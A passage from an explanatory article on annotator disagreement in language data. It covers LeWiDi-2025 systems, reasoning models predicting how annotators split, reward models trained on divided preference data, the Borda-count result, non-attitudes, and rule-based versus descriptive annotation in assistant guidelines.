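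Predicting soft labels was easier. Most of the teams that entered the irony task beat the baseline for soft labels, and two, Opt-ICL and PromotionGo, tied for first. PromotionGo entered nothing else and scored 0.428 without using any information about annotators. Its developers reworded the training texts and translated them into other languages and back, trained several copies of a multilingual model, and averaged the results. PromotionGo is an exception to the organisers' remark that all the best systems used some form of annotator information. Predicting how divided people are may therefore not require modelling each person.

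PromotionGo's developers also trained directly on the Manhattan distance that the organisers would use for scoring. That is sensible in a competition, but as described earlier, with panels of five, predicting unanimity can score better than predicting the true share.

Systems that track individual annotators can also perform poorly. Sawkar and colleagues and Sarumi and colleagues both used annotator-aware designs and had full access to the individual labels, but their systems scored worse than the most-common-answer baseline on both tasks for irony and sarcasm, and on individual labels for paraphrase.

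### Why did a small model win on the small datasets?

Twinhter used MiniLM, a language model far smaller than those behind Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, and had the best scores on the two datasets that had only four annotators. Its average error on individual paraphrase ratings was 0.8 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 1.2 for Opt-ICL and 3.6 for the baseline.

Nguyen and Thin also tested a version that learned soft labels without annotator information. The table compares the two on soft labels:

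| twinhter | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without annotator information | 0.48 | 0.835 | 2.04 | 0.40 |
| With annotator information | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Annotator information roughly halved the distance where there were four annotators. It improved results a little on irony but made them slightly worse on sarcasm, perhaps because many sarcasm annotators had no recorded details and Nguyen and Thin filled the gaps with the most common value.

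Much of the gain on the small datasets may come from annotators' explanations, though. Annotators there had written short explanations of their labels, and twinhter's input included the explanation by the annotator whose label it was predicting. One annotator justified a rating of −1 with "The companies are different", and a rating of −5 by describing two unrelated topics. A reader can make a good guess at the rating from such a sentence. Nguyen and Thin do not state whether the test items also came with explanations. If they did, the model received each annotator's reasons before it predicted the label. Opt-ICL did not, because it used explanations only in its examples and predicted the new rating first.

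The test sets are also tiny. On soft labels for inference, twinhter's score of 0.233 was statistically tied with the 0.308 from Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025), because fifty items were too few to separate them. Fifty items were also too few to separate the three leaders on soft labels for paraphrase. In *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, Staliunaite and Vlachos had a language model write 128 explanations per item, grouped the explanations by meaning, and used the spread of meanings as a clue to how much people would disagree.

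Even a model that wins fairly on these datasets may have learned little about differences of opinion. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that one paraphrase annotator, Ann3, often rated pairs 0 where the others gave negative ratings, even when the two questions were unrelated. Their models reproduced this pattern for Ann3 and never predicted 0 for two of the annotators who rarely used it. But Ann3 may have agreed with the others about the questions and used 0 to mean "unrelated". A model trained on 400 labels per person can learn a lot about how each person uses the scale without learning anything about how they interpret the text.

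### Past labels or personal background?

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of Opt-ICL one at a time to see which mattered. These are the errors on individual labels:

| Opt-ICL | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one earlier label in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
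| No training on the competition dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| No extra training of either kind | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

An annotator's earlier labels had the most consistent effect. Cutting them to one made results worse on all four datasets and both tasks, significantly so in seven of the eight comparisons. In the paraphrase data, the prompt also gave the annotator's ID, and the model had trained on 400 labels from each annotator, so it could in principle have learned how each one rates. Its error still nearly doubled when the examples were cut. The model evidently made much better use of a person's labels in the prompt than of what it had learned about that person in training.

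Training on the competition data helped only where there was plenty of it. Without that step, Opt-ICL would have scored 0.316 on irony, the same as the most-common-label baseline. A larger Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and no extra training did only slightly better, at 0.312. On inference, the model with no extra training had a lower error than the full system, but the difference was not significant.

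Demographic details made no significant difference on three datasets and a slight difference on irony, but other teams got more from them. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* reports that combining demographic factors improved its models, although a single factor sometimes did best. Leonardelli and colleagues add that nationality and ethnicity brought the largest gains. Sarumi and colleagues often got better results from an annotator's labelling style than from demographics.

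These findings are compatible. McMaster's models had no examples of a person's earlier labels, so a profile gave them information they could not get elsewhere. Opt-ICL already had between 16 and 35 labels from the same person, and a person's age adds little to examples of how they rate sarcasm. This also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a clear difference between groups did little to help predict any one member's answer.

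When a dataset has only four annotators, a profile such as "male, 26, Chinese, master's student" may well match only one of them, and the model can use it to identify that person. Nguyen and Thin's large gains on these small datasets are therefore not evidence that age or nationality shapes how people judge paraphrases.

Every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in training, so none of these methods was tested on new people. Sorensen and Choi list adaptation to new people as a potential advantage of their method. This is reasonable, since the prompt can hold anyone's labels, but a new annotator would still have to supply some. The method is also slow. Without optimisation, it took 23.5 hours to process the irony test set on one high-end graphics processor.

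### Can a language model predict the split on its own?

For most new tasks, developers don't have past labels from each annotator. They might hope that a language model was trained on enough human argument to predict where people will disagree.

Even with examples in the prompt, Ignatev and colleagues' models often predicted that all annotators would agree on items that looked straightforward but weren't. In one, a post recalls silver rupees and the days when small coins could keep a person fed, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half the annotators called the reply ironic. Ignatev and colleagues wonder whether such cases mean that language models can never fully reflect the range of human views, but a few misread examples are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The choice of model also mattered. On individual irony labels, Llama and Claude Haiku had errors of about 0.38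 to 0.40, well above the baseline's 0.316. Ignatev and colleagues attribute these errors to weak support for some of the nine languages.

Another 2025 team, BoN Appetite, tried to improve its predictions by using more computation for each one. Leonardelli and colleagues report that averaging several outputs or taking a vote among them reliably helped, but picking the best one, a technique from mathematics, did not transfer well.

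Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked a similar question about models that write out long chains of reasoning before they respond. These models are trained on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. The training rewards the one right answer, which could prepare them poorly for questions that have several.

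Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models, in five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They had the chat models answer immediately in one test and asked them to reason step by step in another. The data covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and people's preferences between chatbot responses. Each prompt included the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider possible disagreement, and the model then predicted the share of annotators who would say yes.

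Asking for that share directly worked much better than asking the question ten times and counting the answers. The stated figure was closer to the human split in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items. Counting answers was better for predicting the majority label, so tuning a system to predict either the split or the majority label may make it worse at predicting the other.

To study real disagreement, Ni and colleagues selected 200 contested items per task, on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. On these items, the reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons, while step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models in 70%. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers makes models worse at predicting disagreement, but that reasoning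 itself does not.

They also read 40 cases in which the largest reasoning model and its chat counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took into account people from different backgrounds. This is a plausible mechanism, but they selected the cases because the two models differed.

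The contested items are a weaker test than they seem. The minority share is always between a third and a half, so always answering "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. Averaged over the five model sizes, the language models did worse than that on every dataset, with errors of 0.19 to 0.29 regardless of reasoning method. A low error on these items can mean that a model detects disagreement, or only that its estimates stay near 50%.

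Randomly chosen items are a fairer test, because people agree on many of them and constant hedging lowers a model's score. The reasoning models came closer to the human split on these items in 62% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues write that this advantage was not significant, but they mark it as significant in their table. The reasoning models were worse at predicting the majority label, and were not clearly better or worse at telling divisive items from the rest.

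The comparison also depends on how the chat models are prompted. On the contested items, when the prompt contained no examples, the reasoning models had a lower average error than chat models answering at once on four of the five datasets. Chat models that reasoned step by step had a lower average error than the reasoning models on all five. DeepSeek had also trained four of the five reasoning models to imitate the largest model's written reasoning, rather than training them directly on checkable answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking a chat model to reason before it estimates how annotators will split, but much weaker evidence for blaming training on checkable answers. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

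Giving the models five example items, chosen to show both agreement and disagreement, improved their performance on hate speech but worsened it on chatbot preferences. This doesn't contradict Opt-ICL's results, because Opt-ICL's examples showed how one person labels, while these five showed how a crowd had voted on unrelated items.

On some tasks, models trained on human labels still predict disagreement better than language models do. Ni and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of items with several labels each. On random hate speech items, the better one's predicted variance correlated at 0.55 with the variance of the human labels, compared with 0.46 for the best language model.

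Chatbot preferences were much harder to predict. On the contested pairs, one of the small models had an average error of 0.094, about half that of the best language model, and Ni and colleagues count this in favour of human labels. But on random pairs its correlation with human variance was 0.003, so it had probably learned to answer close to 50% regardless of the responses. The best language model's correlation was 0.23, so even it could only weakly predict which chatbot answers would divide people.

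## Do people disagree about chatbot answers too, and what does a reward model make of it?

Annotators often disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better, but outsiders long had little way to study this because public preference datasets had either one annotator or one merged label for each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments from two such datasets, with help from the datasets' creators, and examined why annotators disagreed.

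In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. They could call a tie or judge one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
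| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

A pair counts as diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Both kappas are far below the 0.67 that Carletta's convention requires for even tentative conclusions. HelpSteer2's main release excluded the most disputed pairs, so anyone who trained on it saw less disagreement than there was.

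One dissenter is enough to split a panel, so the 39% doesn't mean that the public is deeply divided on two pairs in five. Leaving ties aside, if one person in eight chose the less popular response on every pair, about 41% of four-person panels would split. Mistakes could account for some of the splits. The attentive workers in Nie and colleagues' study missed about 8% of easy questions, and mistakes at that rate would split 28% of panels.

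### What people disagree about

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how well they agreed.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
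| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got two answers, one 356 words long and the other 53. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. In one response the chatbot described itself as a robust server, and in the other it imitated the server's command line. Both are fair readings of the request.

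The percentages in each column add up to more than 160 because a pair can have several causes. They are also rough, because with samples this small a figure of 40% could easily be off by ten points, and because the three coders did not fully agree (their alphas were 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its row for errors covers mistakes in the chatbot's response that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. The table has no row for annotators who misread a response or clicked carelessly. A coder who sees a very long answer next to a short one can attribute the disagreement to length, but the annotator may have had some other reason, or none. Still, length and format come up so often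 that a good part of the disagreement is probably about things that have no right answer.

### What should a reward model learn from a split vote?

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and call the difference between the two scores, r_A − r_B, the reward gap. If developers train on every annotator's choice, the average penalty is

penalty = −0.6 × ln P − 0.4 × ln(1 − P)

where P = logistic(gap) is the Bradley-Terry probability that someone prefers A. As with the toxic comment earlier, the penalty is smallest when P matches the split, here 0.6. That requires

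gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the developers take a majority vote first, only −ln P remains, just as if everyone preferred A, and a wider gap always lowers it a little more.

| Reward gap | P | Penalty, all labels | Penalty, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

In practice the gap stays finite, because one network has to fit thousands of pairs and developers eventually stop training. But every step of training on the majority label widens the gap.

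The size of the gap matters when developers use the reward model to train an assistant. The assistant that maximizes the objective given earlier (average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model) multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β). If the starting model was equally likely to give either response and β is 1, a gap of 0.41 makes the assistant give A 60% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88%. With β at 0.1, even the correct gap of 0.41 makes it give A about 98% of the time. An accurate reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant's responses will reflect the split.

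### What reward models actually learned

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models, built on an 8-billion-parameter Meta language model, once on majority labels and once on all the labels. They tested the models on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that a reward model gave to whichever response it scored higher, so 0.5 is the lowest possible value.

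| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

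When trained on majority labels, the MultiPref reward model was slightly more confident about pairs that divided annotators than about pairs they agreed on. Training on all labels lowered its confidence everywhere and left it almost equally confident about both kinds of pair, with probabilities of 0.663 and 0.669 (reward gaps of about 0.68 and 0.70). It was even more confident about pairs where annotators held strong preferences on both sides.

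Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that standard reward models strongly favor one response even when people disagree. This describes the MultiPref model trained on majority labels well. For the model trained on all labels, though, 0.663 is a reasonable probability for a divided pair, since it amounts to a two-to-one split. That model fails on the agreed pairs, where the probability should be close to 1.

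Other figures in the paper support this. Over all the MultiPref test pairs, the model trained on all labels had an average confidence of 0.647 and matched 64.8% of individual annotators' choices, so its confidence was about right on average. The model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.762 but matched only 66.3%. Training on all the labels seems to have corrected the general overconfidence without teaching the model which pairs people disagree on. The derivation above applies to a single pair with a known split, whereas a reward model has to predict the split on a new pair from the text alone.

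Zhang and colleagues directly tested how well a small reward gap identifies the response pairs that strongly divide annotators. The standard reward models had ROC AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The gap is a poor signal of disagreement even in theory, because the correct gap is 0 both when everybody finds two responses equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues' own reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response, had AUCs of up to 0.65.

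### Automated judges name winners too

Developers often have a language model compare responses because it costs much less than paying people. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge with a widely used prompt that allowed ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed, in 57.3% of pairs compared with 64.6%.

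A judge that picks a winner when annotators disagree may be right, since three of the four annotators may have preferred the same response. But a developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell a clear win from a matter of taste, and the judge's own preferences can then decide the result. When annotators disagreed about a pair with one complying response and one refusal, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it favoured refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help, while refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time.

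This can distort a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests with an automated judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, one of the tested chatbots asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost five times. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an assistant designed to refuse or ask in such cases would lose marks for doing what its developers intended.

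### Pooled preferences as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry on preferences pooled from many people ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last.

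Suppose 60% of annotators rank response A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A:

| Response | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes A the Condorcet winner in voting theory. But B has a higher Borda score because nobody ranks it last.

A reward model gets the same order because it gives each response a single reward, which has to fit all of that response's comparisons. If developers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are those at which each response's predicted win rates add up to its actual ones. A's win rates are 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, a total of 1.2. B's are 0.4 against A and 1 against C, a total of 1.4. These totals are the Borda scores, and a response needs a higher reward to reach a higher total. The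 fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, although 60% do.

Without comparisons with C, A would have led B by 0.41. Including them puts B ahead, even though everybody thinks C is worse than B. How often developers compare each pair can also change which response wins.

People could disagree about whether B is the wrong winner. Everyone ranks it first or second, while two people in five rank A last. A developer might well want this compromise, but should choose it knowingly. *Borda* is only one way to combine votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work that connects machine learning with voting theory, points out that every method of learning from pooled preferences contains some rule for collective decisions.

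Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count can reward dishonesty. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. Someone paid to compare responses has little reason to lie, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot might.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units. But four in five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores showing it 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that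 no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could hand control to the people with the most extreme views.

Their theorem covers anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, including the question the annotators were answering. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They then collected pairs of one safe and one harmful response to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs when trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, 52.4% when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 25.1% when trained on both. The annotators need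 not have disagreed, because they had answered different questions and the pooled data didn't record which question each comparison answered.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed set of responses, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real preference data is very different. MultiPref has two responses in each pair, and with only two options the Borda count and a majority vote always agree. They can conflict only indirectly, when a reward model applies what it learned from one pair to others. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of responses and changes while developers are still collecting data. The Borda result is a sound reason to distrust pooled scores, but it doesn't show how often a deployed reward model favours the wrong response.

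### Choices with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that each choice reflects a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that it always does. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described earlier.) They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when he asked them the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The respondent has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

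A non-attitude is neither an error, because there was no right answer to miss, nor a perspective. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Someone might rate a chatbot's neutral answer about a celebrity highly one day for being balanced and poorly the next for being evasive.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, where the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". After reading the cases, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

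These 44 cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked them for being inconsistent. The same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of all 683 pairs of nearly identical items, so most scores were fairly steady. The classification may also have missed reasons for some of the changes. For example, a greeting might deserve a lower score if the annotator had just seen a better one.

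The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. It was used to test whether people gave similar ratings to prompts that mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. There were only three pairs of equivalent prompts, though, so the percentage could easily change with a different set.

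Inconsistent annotators could also shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the gap, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. The researchers found no annotator traits that would let developers screen out inconsistent people in advance, and they leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

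Both datasets use scores, while most reward models learn from comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people may have firmer views when they compare two concrete responses, especially if one is clearly better. But if non-attitudes do occur in comparisons, a reward model cannot distinguish them from real preferences. A 60-40 split in favour of A could come from a population in which 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, or from one in which 80% have no preference and choose at random while the other 20% prefer A. The correct reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, even though an assistant that always gave A would disappoint nobody in the second population.

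Perspectivists who keep every label face the same difficulty. The individual labels that Zhang and colleagues released can't resolve it unless some annotators judged the same pair more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small number of items, which takes much less work than repeating the whole task.

### When more than one answer would do

Making people choose between two answers can also make them look more divided, or more united, than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone who accepts both still has to pick one.

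Chua and colleagues therefore asked people to judge each response separately. A language model generated prompts from topics that recurred in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and three models answered each prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants, with three assigned to each of 107 prompts, marked every response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, and in 70% of these 321 judgments the participant accepted more than one response. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two participants. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the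 second one.

The 79% is weak evidence of a hidden consensus, because it follows almost entirely from how often participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of 963, or about 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. On 21.5% of prompts, all three participants accepted the same two or more responses, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, so they were presumably not choosing at random. The results still show that people often accept several answers, but there is little sign that they agreed on which ones.

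Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they describe each prompt as having one winner, which is stricter than what a reward model does. A reward model scores every response, so two good answers can both score highly. If everyone is equally happy with both and the choices split evenly, the two answers should get the same score.

A reward model does lose information about whether a response is acceptable at all. Since only differences between scores count, a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can produce identical data. Forced choices can also create disagreement where there was none, because two annotators who would be content with either response may pick different ones. MultiPref partly avoids this by allowing ties, but a tie doesn't show whether the annotator liked both responses or neither.

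## Why would the makers of an assistant want labels that converge?

Part of the disagreement in preference data comes from what developers ask annotators to do. Annotators asked which of two responses they like better will give varied answers, but they should agree more when asked to check responses against a written rule. The makers of assistants have several reasons to want that agreement.

### Personal views or a written rule?

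Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view that the developers have written into the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior.

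To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, made the same judgment with only a short definition.

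| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for larger groups. It is only 0.20 for the first row because one label was much more common than the other, so two people would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

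Telling the control group to apply vague criteria did not improve agreement, and its members disagreed about much the same posts as the people giving personal views. Annotators given a vague rule apparently fall back on their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues warn that many language datasets come from instructions like these and end up in an "undesirable middle ground", where the labels neither record a range of beliefs that anyone can interpret nor reflect one belief consistently. Someone who finds a minority label in such a dataset can't tell whether the annotator held a different view or misread the rule.

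Under a prescriptive aim, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and either way something needs fixing. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) introduces a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text. Its annotators disagreed too often at first, and after the instructions were rewritten, the share of unanimous judgments about whether a response was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

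Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the rule is good. Twenty people can consistently apply a definition of hate speech that leaves out a group it should protect. The case for converging labels therefore has to depend on what developers need them for, and there are five distinct arguments.

### An assistant has to give some answer

A chatbot must either send a reply or not, even when annotators are split 60/40 on it, so its developers may conclude that annotators should agree on an answer first. Developers seldom state this reasoning, but their practice suggests it. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers who worry about users' differing preferences often enforce one policy for everyone, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the assistant should refuse.

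The best reply is that ordinary training already turns a split vote into nearly uniform behaviour. As shown earlier, a 60-40 split in favour of response A gives a correct reward gap of 0.41, and training multiplies the assistant's starting odds of giving A by e^(gap/β). When the penalty strength β is 0.1, this multiplier is (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58, so an assistant that started with even odds gives A about 58 times for every time it gives B. The table shows the results for other splits.

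| Annotators who prefer A | Correct reward gap | Odds of A after training | Share of responses that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | nearly 100% |

If the developers had instead taken a majority vote on the 60-40 pair and the gap had grown to 2, A's share would have risen from 98% to nearly 100%. Few users would notice the change, because the assistant's behaviour converges even when the labels don't.

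This depends on β being small and on where the assistant starts. If the starting model gave A once in a hundred responses, multiplying those odds by 58 would raise A's share to only 37%. The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the right gap, and the ones Zhang and colleagues tested barely distinguished pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. But none of these problems is a reason to think that annotators must agree before an assistant can behave consistently.

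With an even split, however, the correct gap is zero, so the formula leaves the assistant unchanged, and any small error in the reward model determines which response it favors. If the reward model gives longer responses an undeserved bonus of 0.2, the assistant will pick the longer one 88% of the time, just as it would with a real 55-45 majority for that response. A bonus of 0.5 for B would overturn even a 60-40 majority for A, leaving A in only 28% of responses.

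Meta tries to keep training from rewarding style at the expense of substance. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), its report on the chat characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes how the team tracks response length, formatting and emoji, comparing how often these features appear in the responses annotators chose and in those they rejected. The assistant can also pick up stylistic habits by imitating earlier messages in the conversation. In one experiment, this raised the average number of emoji per response from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, even though the team had hidden all emoji from the reward model.

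Making annotators agree would not help much with an even split. If the annotators have no reason to favour either response, using the majority label is as arbitrary as giving the longer response a bonus. The developers need a way other than the vote to decide such cases.

### Labels should apply a standard, not record taste

The makers of an assistant might want labels to converge on a written standard because such labels carry out a decision that the company has made and can defend, rather than recording what a few annotators happen to like. Röttger and colleagues make this argument for content moderation, where a company needs its own policy enforced even though other policies would be reasonable.

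OpenAI applied the idea to refusals in its work on rule-based rewards. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Mu and others (2024) distinguished types of refusal, such as soft and hard, and set rules for when each is appropriate. OpenAI now has a much broader public document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Some of its rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users and developers can override. For example, a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking the chatbot to "roast" him.

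OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company thinks even very capable models need a written spec. Models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone accepts, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make all the decisions. OpenAI wants a standard, then, because careful annotators would disagree.

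The strongest reply is that a standard suits some features of a response much better than others, and OpenAI seems to have accepted this. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. At the same time it removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company did this because it believes style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture.

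OpenAI kept a firmer default for objectivity. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not guess from what it knows about them that they want one. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat. He should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling unless he explicitly asks for a partisan view.

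This division fits the evidence from preference data, where length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement. If developers wrote a detailed rule about length and trained annotators to apply it, the annotators would agree very closely on something the company now leaves to the user. Joanne Jang of OpenAI had conceded something similar in February 2025, saying that no single set of behaviour standards would please everyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

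*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, distinguishes between having its model follow clear rules and cultivating good judgment in it. Anthropic relies less on rules, though it acknowledges that they are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that they make violations easier to identify. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the document as a move away from a list of principles and towards explaining why certain behaviour matters, and reports that Anthropic uses it to create synthetic training data. A developer that does this can worry less about whether annotators agree, but has to worry more about whether readers of the document do.

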